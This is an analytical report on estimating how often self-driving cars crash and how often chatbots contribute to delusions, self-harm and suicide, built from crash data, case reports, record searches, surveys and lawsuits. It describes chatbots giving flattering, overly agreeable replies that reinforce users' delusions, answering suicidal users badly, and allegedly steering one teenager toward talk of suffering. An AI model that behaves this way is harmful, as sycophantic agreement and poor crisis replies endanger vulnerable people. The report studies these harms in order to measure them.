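In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. If severe crashes were a leading indicator, minor crashes should have become more frequent afterwards. Nobody could test this, because both companies took their cars off the road. Uber stopped testing within nine days, and Cruise's reported collisions in California fell from 6–8 a month to almost none. In the AI Incident Database, the standardised number of incidents was higher in the six months after Cruise stopped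 than in the six months before, though not significantly. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to the press coverage.

Minor crashes came first in California's records, since Cruise was already reporting several each month before the dragging. When companies have to report every scrape, regulators can learn about the milder harm without waiting for a serious injury.

It would be more useful to know whether Cruise had more minor crashes per mile than its competitors before October 2023. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, covers 736 crashes on public roads in which the automation was engaged. The researchers estimated that only 22% were serious enough that a human driver would have had to report them to the police. Waymo had 89 of these and Cruise had 50, but the researchers had mileage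 figures only for Waymo, so they could not compare the companies' crash rates.

Much more data is now available for Waymo. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires operators of self-driving cars to report crashes, including those with only minor damage. Waymo uses these reports to calculate its crash rates, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and compares them with the rates for human drivers in the same cities.

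| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo has an interest in these results, but it publishes the identification numbers of the crash reports so that other researchers can check the results. The all-injury figure for human drivers includes an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that the regulator estimates are not reported to the police.

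Waymo's cars have lower rates of both mild and severe crashes than human drivers, just as mines with fewer deaths tended to have fewer injuries. But the ratio of injury crashes to serious ones can still differ. Human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every crash with a serious injury or death. That ratio is fairly steady across cities, at 17 to 20 in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, though it is 29 in Atlanta. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes and only three serious ones, a ratio of 61.

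An analyst who knew only about Waymo's three serious crashes and used the human ratio to estimate its injury crashes would have arrived at 54, less than a third of the true number. A severity ratio that worked reasonably well for human drivers in four cities would have failed for Waymo's self-driving cars in the same places.

Waymo's ratio is based on only three serious crashes, so it could be anywhere from about 20 to 300. Differences in recording may also raise it, because Waymo counts any crash in which someone alleges an injury. But Waymo's cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. They had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had over the same distance, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers.

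Severe crashes are also too rare to give a quick warning. If Waymo's rate of serious crashes doubled, it would take roughly a billion miles of driving to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, compared with about 17 million miles for a doubling in injury crashes. For a fleet with compulsory reporting, minor crashes are therefore the better early indicator of a general decline in safety, although they might not reveal a fault that caused only rare and very serious crashes.

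### Estimating crashes from near misses

Near misses are even more common, and traffic researchers use them to estimate how many crashes to expect. They often measure a near miss by its *time to collision*, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction.

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes how to do this with *extreme value theory*, a branch of statistics for estimating the chance of events more extreme than any yet observed. Researchers choose a threshold, such as 1.5 seconds, and keep only the near misses with a shorter time to collision. They fit a curve, called a generalised Pareto distribution, to how far each one falls below the threshold, and then extend it to zero. The chance that a near miss below a threshold of *u* seconds turns out to be a crash is

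**P(crash) = (1 + *ξu* / *s*)^(−1/*ξ*)**

where *s* sets the typical distance below the threshold and *ξ* (the Greek letter xi) sets how quickly the most dangerous events become rarer. When *ξ* is 0, the formula becomes *e*^(−*u*/*s*).

The table shows how much the answer depends on *ξ* for a hypothetical junction with 5,000 near misses a year below 1.5 seconds and an *s* of 0.3.

| *ξ* | Share of near misses that are crashes | Crashes a year |
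|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 150 | 34 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 5 |
| −0.15 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.5 |
| −0.2 | None | 0 |

If the best estimate of *ξ* were −0.1 and researchers had observed only 100 near misses, the margin of error would be about ±0.18, so they could not rule out any row of the table. With all 5,000 near misses, the margin would be about ±0.025. Self-driving cars should suit the method well because their sensors can record near misses continuously.

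*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* cites studies from 2018 and 2023 in which extreme value theory predicted crash frequency more accurately than regression models. Extreme value theory also doesn't need crash records, which a new vehicle won't have. Its estimates can still be far from the true number of crashes, even when they are better than those from regression. This paper applies the method to simulated traffic, so the simulated drivers' near misses must also be realistic.

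The method also assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. This is reasonable for a car that sometimes brakes a little late, because braking later still would cause a crash, but much less so for a car that occasionally fails to recognise a pedestrian at all. Such a car might have very few near misses before it killed someone, and the curve fitted to its late braking would not reflect that risk. The assumption matters just as much when researchers use extreme value theory to forecast rare failures of AI models.

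## Delusions linked to chatbots: from case reports to rates

Researchers who study delusions in chatbot users have no equivalent of California's collision records to check their figures against. They started from one psychiatrist's hunch, then described individual patients, and have tried to estimate how common the problem is only since 2025. Their estimates range from one person in 1,400 to one in 100,000, largely because they counted different things.

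### A warning and the first cases

After trying ChatGPT, Søren Dinesen Østergaard had a "gut feeling" that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. In August 2023 he published an editorial arguing that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, might set off delusions in such people, especially if the chatbot agreed with far-fetched ideas. He knew of no real cases, so he made up examples, such as a person who thinks a foreign intelligence agency is spying on them through the chatbot.

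Users and their relatives later began to email him about similar episodes. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reported that monthly views of the editorial rose from about 100 in May 2025 to more than 1,300 in June. The number of ChatGPT users took about a year to triple, so most of a thirteenfold rise in a month must reflect greater attention to the subject rather than growth in use. News coverage had surged soon after an update made ChatGPT too flattering.

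Doctors' case reports are better evidence than emails because the doctor has examined the patient. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis. She had worked on language models. López González writes in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that she hoped a chatbot could digitally resurrect her brother, who had died three years earlier. The chatbot told her she wasn't crazy. She had also been going without sleep, which can bring on psychosis by itself.

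*Machine madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) described a patient whose psychosis also involved drugs. The man who thought he could protect Europe from American tariffs had not used drugs. Seven months after he left hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full-time. Østergaard and his co-author Klaus Munkholm conclude that his case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It is one of the strongest cases so far, although some people have a first manic episode in their twenties without any chatbot involvement.

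More detail about each patient doesn't show how common these delusions are among chatbot users. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports on a Stanford-led analysis of 391,562 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were flattering or overly agreeable. This helps explain how a delusion grows, but the study included only people who reported harm. If chatbots flatter all users this often, the figure doesn't explain why these 19 became deluded and others did not.

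### Counting through acquaintances

The first attempt at a rate came from a reader survey reported in Scott Alexander's blog post *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (2025). It asked readers whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. Alexander, a psychiatrist, did not tell readers the subject beforehand, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to take part. The 4,156 responses described 77 cases.

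Epidemiologists use a similar method, called network scale-up, to estimate the size of groups that are hard to survey, such as people who inject drugs. A survey of a few thousand people would probably find no one with a very rare condition, but each of them can report on many others:

**share affected = cases reported ÷ (respondents × people each respondent knows)**

Alexander assumed that each reader had about 50 relatives and co-workers in addition to the 100 friends. That gives 4,156 × 150, or 623,400 people, and a rate of about 1 in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

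The obvious weakness of the estimate is that it assumes each reader was thinking of 150 people, which is a guess. To check it, Alexander asked the same readers how many people close to them had an identical twin or were called Michael. Assuming 150 people per reader, the survey gave 0.3% for twins, against a known rate of 0.4%, and 1.2% for Michaels, against 1.3% in the United States. If readers had been thinking of only 75 people each, both results would have been about half the known rate. The twin result suggests they were thinking of about 112 people each, which would change the estimate only to 1 in 6,000.

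These checks are impressive for such a crude method, but they test only the denominator. People who know that a friend is named Michael may still not know that he has spent the past month convinced that a chatbot is a god. Alexander accepts this and says the estimate covers only psychosis that friends would notice.

Errors in the other direction could be just as large. If 1% of the readers wrongly described an odd friend as psychotic, they would have produced 42 false cases, more than half of the total. The same number of mistakes would make almost no difference to an estimate for a name as common as Michael.

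Alexander tried to deal with this by reading the descriptions, 66 of which were clear enough to classify. Six did not seem to involve psychosis at all. The other 60 fell into four groups:

| What the reader described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had another major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| Had no known risk factor and developed odd ideas, but stayed mostly normal | 16 |
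| Had no known risk factor and became fully psychotic | 6 |

Only the last group matches what many people imagine when they hear about AI psychosis. It makes up a tenth of the cases, so Alexander's strict estimate is a tenth of the loose one, or 1 in 100,000 people a year. The group has only six cases, so chance alone could make the strict estimate wrong by a factor of two or more. Alexander also assumed there was no risk factor if the reader didn't mention one, but friends often don't know about a family history of schizophrenia.

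The 16 people with odd ideas are the closest that any of these estimates comes to a count of milder harm. There were about three of them in the count for every new psychosis, but the true ratio is probably much higher, because a friend is much more likely to notice a breakdown than a new interest in crystals.

Alexander offered the figures as an order-of-magnitude estimate when nobody else had tried to make one. The denominator includes acquaintances who never used a chatbot, so the rate among users would be higher.

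### Searching medical records

Østergaard's group found the 38 Danish cases by searching the records of 53,974 people who had contact with psychiatric services in one region between September 2022 and June 2025. They searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variations and misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested. Of 10.7 million notes, 181 contained one of these terms. Two researchers read those notes and agreed that chatbots might have harmed 38 of the patients. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five).

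That is about 1 patient in 1,400 for any harm and 1 in 4,900 for delusions. The researchers warned against treating their results as a rate, because staff had not routinely asked patients about chatbots. Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that part of the increase over time probably came from staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might have helped them, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. A search only for harm would have missed these cases, though they don't show that the benefits and harms balance.

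The largest study so far comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and then read the notes to see what part it had played. This left 73 patients:

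| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot use had worsened the psychosis ("AI psychosis") | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, but no record of chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Ordinary chatbot use, such as looking for recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

The second group, patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, was as large as the group whose illness chatbot use had worsened. A search that counted every psychotic patient with a delusion about AI would therefore have doubled the number of cases. Caldwell and Ho point out that delusions often reflect the themes of their time, as when patients believed that the radio was talking to them.

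The 28 patients in the first group are 0.013% of the 215,712 people in mental health care at Vanderbilt, or 1 in 7,700. That total includes people in treatment for anxiety, depression and other conditions, although Bergson and colleagues describe the figure as the rate among people diagnosed with psychosis. The rate among patients with psychosis must be much higher. If 5% of the total had a psychotic disorder, it would be about 1 in 385.

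### Counting signs of psychosis among users

Unlike the doctors, OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT, so it can estimate rates. In October 2025, it estimated from searches of conversations that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The three figures can't be added together because some users belong to more than one group.

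Finding a rare condition this way is difficult even with a very good detector. Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show such signs. A detector has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that it finds 90% of them, and a *specificity* of 99.9%, meaning that it correctly passes over 99.9% of everyone else. Among a million users, the results would be:

| | Showing signs | Not showing signs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
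| Flagged | 630 | 999 | 1,629 |
| Not flagged | 70 | 998,301 | 998,371 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

With *p* as the true share of users who show signs, the proportion of flags that are right is

**sensitivity × *p* / [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)] = 630 / 1,629 = 39%**

Three in five flags are therefore wrong, even though the detector wrongly flags only one healthy user in a thousand. Perfect sensitivity would raise the share of correct flags only from 39% to 41%, while a specificity of 99.99% would raise it to 86%.

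A detector whose flags are correct 39% of the time may still be good enough for deciding when ChatGPT should answer more carefully, because a mistake does the user very little harm. But it is a poor way to count people, since in this example it would flag 0.16% of users, more than twice the true share.

OpenAI says that it has to tolerate some false flags to find enough of the real cases, but its announcement does not give the detector's sensitivity or specificity. It also doesn't explain whether 0.07% is the share of users the detector flagged or an estimate that OpenAI corrected for errors. If 0.07% is the share flagged, the true share depends heavily on tiny differences in specificity:

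| Specificity | True share of users, if the detector flags 0.07% and finds 90% of real cases |
|---|---|
| 99.93% | 0 |
| 99.95% | 0.022% |
| 99.99% | 0.067% |
| 100% | 0.078% |

At a specificity of 99.93%, every flag could be a mistake. OpenAI could reduce this uncertainty by having clinicians read a random sample of flagged conversations and publishing how many were real cases. Estimating how many cases the detector misses would be harder, because in the example above clinicians would have to read the conversations of about 14,000 unflagged users to find one missed case.

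Even if accurate, OpenAI's 0.07% figure would measure symptoms whatever their cause, and schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300. A change in the figure after a new model's release would be more informative, if OpenAI kept its method the same. OpenAI's definitions also cover less severe signs, such as isolated delusions, but it has not published a figure for these. The ratio of less severe signs to severe ones would be very useful for estimating milder harm.

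### Why the rates do not agree or disagree

| Source | Who counts as a case | Out of whom | Over what period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, loose | People whose friends or relatives noticed "AI psychosis" | Readers' acquaintances | About a year | 1 in 8,000 (0.012%) |
| Alexander, strict | The same, with full psychosis and no known risk factor | Readers' acquaintances | About a year | 1 in 100,000 (0.001%) |
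| Danish records | Patients whom chatbots may have harmed in any way | Psychiatric patients | 33 months | 1 in 1,400 (0.07%) |
| Bergson and colleagues | Patients whose psychosis chatbot use had worsened | Mental health patients | 40 months | 1 in 7,700 (0.013%) |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users | One week | 1 in 1,400 (0.07%) |

The close match between Alexander's loose estimate and the Vanderbilt figure is a coincidence, as is the one between the Danish figure and OpenAI's. The Danish 0.07% includes eating disorders and covers nearly three years, while OpenAI's figure covers a single week and includes people ChatGPT never harmed.

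Converting OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% to a yearly one requires knowing how often the same users reappear. The yearly figure is 0.07% if the same users are counted every week and 3.6% if different users are counted each week.

The 28 Vanderbilt cases average about eight a year, or 1 in 26,000 patients. Alexander's rough estimate for ordinary acquaintances is three times as high. Psychiatric patients are very unlikely to be safer than the general public, so at least one figure must be badly wrong as a measure of how often chatbots worsen psychosis. Vanderbilt's doctors probably recorded only a small share of the cases, and Alexander's readers may have counted many people who were merely eccentric.

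Bergson and colleagues nevertheless write that their 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's estimates. OpenAI's figure for users is more than five times as high, and even equal figures would not support each other. The Danish figure for delusions alone, 1 in 4,900, is a better comparison for the Vanderbilt result because both depend on what psychiatric staff wrote down. These two figures are reasonably close, which suggests that staff in both places recorded such cases at similarly low rates.

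### Who is vulnerable

The Vanderbilt study used a classification by John Torous, a psychiatrist at Harvard Medical School, and two colleagues. It sorts cases by the part the chatbot played:

| Role of the chatbot | Meaning | Vanderbilt patients |
|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Sets off symptoms in someone who was previously healthy | 3 (11%) |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that already existed | 18 (64%) |
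| Co-author | Develops a harmful story with the user over many exchanges | 0 |
| Object | Becomes the subject of the delusion | 6 (21%) |
| None of these | | 1 (4%) |

Of the patients, 64% had existing symptoms and 61% were in their first psychotic episode. These groups can overlap because psychosis often develops over months, and a person can be suspicious or confused for a long time before a doctor diagnoses anything. At least five patients had been in a psychiatric hospital before their first episode of psychosis, presumably for something else.

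Julia Sheffield, one of the study's authors, thinks people in the early stages of psychosis are vulnerable because they are trying to make sense of strange new experiences. She describes them as "hungry for answers" in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), and a chatbot will give them answers at any hour.

This is plausible, but the way doctors keep records could also produce some of this pattern. When a patient has psychosis for the first time, doctors look hard for a cause and are more likely to ask about recent habits. Patients who have been ill for years have many more notes, so their records are more likely to mention ordinary uses of ChatGPT, such as looking up a recipe. Both effects would make first episodes look more common in the AI psychosis group than in the group with ordinary use. The numbers are also small, with only three first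 episodes among the 17 ordinary users.

Of the 28 patients, 25 had taken psychiatric medication at some point, but the proportions in the other two groups were similar. Everyone in the study was a psychiatric patient, so it can't measure the risk to people outside mental health care, including those with no psychiatric history.

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Technological folie à deux* that the same basic process could affect anyone, though people with mental illness are probably at greater risk. The title refers to a rare condition in which two people share a delusion. In their account, a user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot agrees, and the user returns with a stronger version, which the chatbot also accepts because its answers depend on the conversation so far. People with psychosis may be more susceptible because they tend to form confident beliefs from little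 evidence. Lonely people may spend more time with the chatbot and have fewer friends to contradict it.

Dohnány and colleagues tested this in 300 simulated conversations between two copies of an OpenAI model, one of them playing a user with some degree of paranoia. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. However, the researchers had told the chatbot to play various characters, some of which encouraged paranoia. The simulations show that such a loop can occur between two models, but not how often it occurs with people.

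Alexander has a similar theory, and thinks there is no clear line between eccentricity and psychosis. That would fit a shift across the whole population, whereas Sheffield's account of early psychosis suggests a susceptible subgroup. The hospital studies fit both possibilities, since neither measured people who were well.

### Was GPT-4o to blame?

Doctors documented 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model with a reputation for flattery. An earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, made this timing one of its main conclusions. The published version still mentions it but adds that the study could not establish causation.

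The 23 months after GPT-4o's release make up 57% of the study period. If the 28 cases had occurred at a steady rate, 16 would have come after the release. ChatGPT also had far more users during those months. Suppose it averaged 100 million weekly users before the release and 500 million afterwards, which roughly fits the published figures. The later period would then contain 87% of all use, and one would expect 24 of the 28 cases to fall in it even if GPT-4o were no more dangerous than earlier models.

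So the timing neither implicates GPT-4o in particular nor rules it out. The records mention ChatGPT in only 15 cases, so at least nine of the 24 later patients may have used something else. OpenAI had also made GPT-5 the default model by the end of the study.

Tests of the models give more direct evidence that they can respond badly. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions of ChatGPT tested often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate answers to psychotic statements. GPT-5 did better than the free version. Such tests can compare models fairly, because every model gets the same statements, but they can't show how many users become ill.

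### The wave that never came

In Harvard's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), Torous says he expected a wave of patients when he read about AI psychosis in the news, but it did not come. He is comfortable saying that chatbots very rarely cause psychosis in people who were previously well. He thinks news reports often leave out a family history of schizophrenia or several nights without sleep. He also thinks that a person who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe a chatbot has supernatural powers would probably develop it even without the chatbot.

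Torous thinks chatbots can do harm because, unlike a television, a chatbot really does talk to the user and can confirm unreasonable ideas. The risk factors he lists are very long conversations, a belief that the chatbot is conscious and perhaps the use of voice. He objects to calling every case "AI psychosis" because it makes the cases a chatbot actually caused harder to find.

Two other psychiatrists, who co-wrote *Technological folie à deux*, have seen patients in their clinics in Britain whose emerging psychosis or mania seemed to involve this kind of feedback. The Vanderbilt researchers began their study after colleagues noticed more patients with delusions related to AI. Østergaard thinks doctors already know enough to warn people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder that chatbots are risky for them, although he agrees that nobody has proved a causal link.

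These experiences are compatible. Vanderbilt's 28 cases came to about one every six weeks, across a medical centre that treated more than 200,000 mental health patients, so most psychiatrists there could have gone the whole period without seeing one.

The background rate also makes a small increase hard to see. NIH's *Development and validation of an electronic health record prediction tool* (2020) reports about 100,000 adolescents and young adults in the United States having a first episode of psychosis each year. Alexander's strict estimate would amount to about 3,400 Americans a year, or roughly 3% of that number. As with heart attacks among rofecoxib users, a single hospital would not notice the difference. Torous's clinic is good evidence that chatbots have not doubled the rate of psychosis, but it can't rule out several thousand extra cases a year across the country.

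At the same background rate, many first psychotic episodes would also follow chatbot use by coincidence. According to RAND figures that the University of Michigan cites, 13% of Americans aged 12 to 21 ask AI for mental health advice, as do 22% of those aged 18 to 21, the ages when psychosis most often begins. If the same shares applied to the 100,000 young people who have a first episode each year, 13,000 to 22,000 of them would have asked a chatbot about their mental health beforehand, even if chatbots had no effect.

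### Testing the strict estimate

Researchers could test whether chatbots cause 3% of first episodes by asking every new patient about chatbot use and asking similar healthy people the same questions. The size of the study would depend on how concentrated the risk is. If it fell only on the 2% of people who use chatbots most heavily, their risk would have to be about 2.8 times normal, and a study of 500 patients and 500 healthy people would have an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were spread across 20% of people, their risk would be only about 1.2 times normal, and the study would need about 3,600 people in each group.

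A difference between the groups could still mean that the illness caused the heavy use, since someone who is becoming manic may spend all night with a chatbot. Later interviews can't easily establish which came first, because patients and relatives may not remember when the strange ideas began. Saved conversations are dated, and they show who first raised an idea and how the chatbot answered. The University of California, San Francisco, where Pierre and colleagues work, plans to study patients' chat logs for this reason, and Bergson and colleagues want future studies to include them.

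## Suicide and self-harm in chatbot conversations

Suicides are much easier to count than delusions because most countries register every death. But suicide is common enough that many people who die this way will have used a chatbot shortly beforehand, whether or not it affected them.

### The lawsuits

Some of the first lawsuits over teenagers' suicides were against Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a group of these cases in January 2026, according to a CNN report that Mengesha and colleagues cite. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports that the company filed for bankruptcy in October and that its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". In December the company announced that its chatbots would keep running under a new owner (*Character.ai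 Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

The law firm Edelson (2026) says it filed the first wrongful death lawsuit against OpenAI in August 2025, over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI under one judge, and by December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product, which strict liability law would cover, or a service, as OpenAI argues. Nine states have also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states that sued in October mainly accuse the company of claiming that harmful products were safe.

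The number of grouped cases nearly tripled in ten months, but that doesn't show that deaths tripled. Lawyers can file a case long after a death, and some cases concern psychosis rather than suicide.

### Deaths that would have happened anyway

About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a chatbot had 100 million users with the same risk, about 14,000 of them would die by suicide in a year, or 270 a week, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone.

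A chatbot that raised the risk of suicide by 1% would cause another 140 deaths a year, more than four times the number of grouped lawsuits. But nobody could distinguish those deaths from the other 14,000 from the death count alone. The heart attacks caused by rofecoxib were hard to detect for the same reason.

Disturbing conversations would also turn up by coincidence. Suppose that one in 20 of the 14,000 people had discussed suicide with the chatbot, and that it replied badly to one in ten of them. Each year, 70 families would find a conversation in which a chatbot had encouraged a relative's suicidal thoughts or failed to discourage them, even if none of the replies had changed the outcome. The bad replies would still be a serious fault in the product, but we could not tell from the 70 conversations how many deaths that fault had caused.

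Some cases look less like coincidence. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the families, says that Mathias Habib, who was 15, had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. The lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into conversations about life as suffering. If the records confirm this, the evidence that ChatGPT contributed to his death would be much stronger than if he had raised the subject himself. But many people who die by suicide have no diagnosed mental illness, so his lack of a history is weak evidence by itself.

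### What could show an effect

To learn from saved conversations whether bad replies make deaths more likely, researchers would need to compare users who died by suicide with similar users who had suicidal thoughts and survived. If 20% of those who died had received a bad reply, compared with 10% of the survivors, a study with about 200 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The result could still be misleading, because people in greater danger may press a chatbot harder or talk to it for longer, and so get more bad replies.

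Researchers could instead compare suicide rates among users and non-users. Detecting a 10% higher risk would take about 12 million people in each group, followed for a year. Users may also differ from non-users in age, loneliness and other ways. National figures are even less sensitive. A 10% higher risk among 100 million Americans would raise the country's total by only about 3%, and the total has changed by that much in a year for other reasons.

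Comparing deaths before and after a sudden change to the product avoids some of these problems, because most of the users stay the same. OpenAI estimates that its 2025 safeguards and improved model reduced inadequate replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If such replies had been causing 700 of the 14,000 deaths a year, a 65% cut would prevent about 230 deaths in six months. Chance alone could make two six-month totals of about 7,000 differ by that much, so the effect would be barely detectable even with a complete record of which users had died.

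### Counting replies instead of deaths

Bad replies are far more common than deaths, so an increase in them is easier to detect. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate the number of bad replies in the United States in 2024 and 2025, using only public information.

They begin with what they call a *monitoring question*, which specifies who or what is at risk, what creates the opportunity for harm, which harm to count and over what period. They ask how many conversations there are each year in which an American user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. A bad reply that the user ignored counts the same as one that came shortly before a death.

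They then look for the smallest number of harms that public records can support, which they call a lower bound. After that, they make their main estimate from whatever related figures they can find. No company publishes the number of such conversations, so they combined several sources:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and about 850 million in December 2025.
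2. About 18% of them were in the United States.
3. ChatGPT's share of visits to the main chatbots fell from about 75% to about 60%. Dividing by this share gives an estimate for all chatbots, which rose from 34 million American weekly users to 243 million.
4. OpenAI found explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in the conversations of 0.15% of its weekly users. For December 2025, this gives about 365,000 relevant conversations a week.
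5. They assumed that 60% of replies were inadequate until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI introduced new models.

If the number of users grew steadily during 2025, their totals break down roughly as follows:

| Period | Relevant conversations | Assumed share with inadequate replies | Conversations with inadequate replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
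| January–July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August–September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
| October–December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 12 million | 33% | 4 million |

Most of the 4 million came before August. On these assumptions, the monthly number of inadequate replies peaked at about 640,000 in July and fell by four-fifths to about 130,000 in December, which was lower than in January. Someone who read only the annual totals would think the problem was still growing at the end of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a single period.

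### What "mitigating" means

The last step is to classify the trend. Mengesha and colleagues use four categories, based on whether exposure and harm per unit of exposure are rising or falling:

| | Harm per conversation falling | Harm per conversation rising |
|---|---|---|
| **More conversations** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Fewer conversations** | Receding | Concentrating |

The researchers classified chatbots and self-harm as "mitigating". To allow for uncertainty, they assumed that each harm estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then repeatedly drew random values from these ranges and classified each result. The final weights were 58.6% for "mitigating", 9.8% for "escalating" and 31.6% for "unclassifiable".

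The 58.6% is easy to misread as the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. Their formulas imply that harm per conversation fell in about 82% of the random draws, rose in about 14% and hardly changed in the rest. The method then deliberately lowers its confidence when the draws disagree. Exposure rose in nearly every draw, so the total weight for the four categories is approximately

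**share of draws with a fall − share with a rise = 82% − 14% = 68%**

The method divides this 68% between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to the draws, and the remaining 32% becomes "unclassifiable".

The weights also depend heavily on how accurate the researchers judge their harm estimates to be. If they assumed the estimates could be wrong by a factor of three instead of two, the weight for "mitigating" would drop to about 39% and "unclassifiable" would become the largest category.

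### How two harms became 110,025

For the lower bound, Mengesha and colleagues had a language model search the AI Incident Database for entries that matched their question and estimate how many harms each entry covered. The model found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and twelve for 2025. The estimated number of harms rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

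Six of the twelve entries for 2025 were about individual people. Three described safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to reply badly, and the last three were *composite entries*, which cover a general problem instead of a single event. One of these was about a warning from the American Psychological Association. Nearly all of the increase came from the other two, which covered OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote various harms.

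The entry about OpenAI's statement should not have counted towards this total. The statement estimates how many users show signs of being suicidal, which is the opportunity for harm in the monitoring question, but not how many received a bad reply. Counting such estimates as harms would make a company that publishes them appear to have caused thousands more harms than one that publishes nothing.

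Mengesha and colleagues say the lower bounds agree with their main estimate on the direction of the trend. This agreement is weak evidence, because OpenAI's announcement contributed to both. But the lower bound had almost no influence on the classification, since even 110,025 is less than 3% of 4 million.

Counting only individual cases, there were two in 2024 and six in 2025. This threefold rise matches the estimated rise in relevant conversations, but the numbers are so small that the match may be a coincidence. A severity ratio would also be an unreliable way to estimate bad replies. There were an estimated 1.2 million bad replies per individual case in 2024 and about 670,000 in 2025. Applying the 2024 ratio to the six cases in 2025 would have given an estimate of 7.2 million bad replies, nearly twice the main estimate.

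### Testing the estimate

The assumed shares of 60%, 20% and 8% are the weakest part of the calculation. Mengesha and colleagues based them on OpenAI's tests, which use conversations that OpenAI chose because its models were likely to handle them badly. OpenAI warns that the error rates in these tests do not represent ordinary traffic.

The real number of inadequate replies may therefore be far below 4 million. If ordinary conversations went wrong only a tenth as often as the test conversations, there would have been 240,000 inadequate replies in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The trend would be the same, because an error that changes both years' totals by the same factor doesn't affect the ratio between them.

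The trend would be wrong if the tests exaggerated the improvement. OpenAI has published several measurements of its update of October 2025, including some in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025):

| Measurement | Compared with | Inadequate replies before and after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | August version of GPT-5 | 23% to 9% | 61% |
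| Separate safety test, suicidal or self-harm intent | August version of GPT-5 | 12.6% to 6.7% | 47% |
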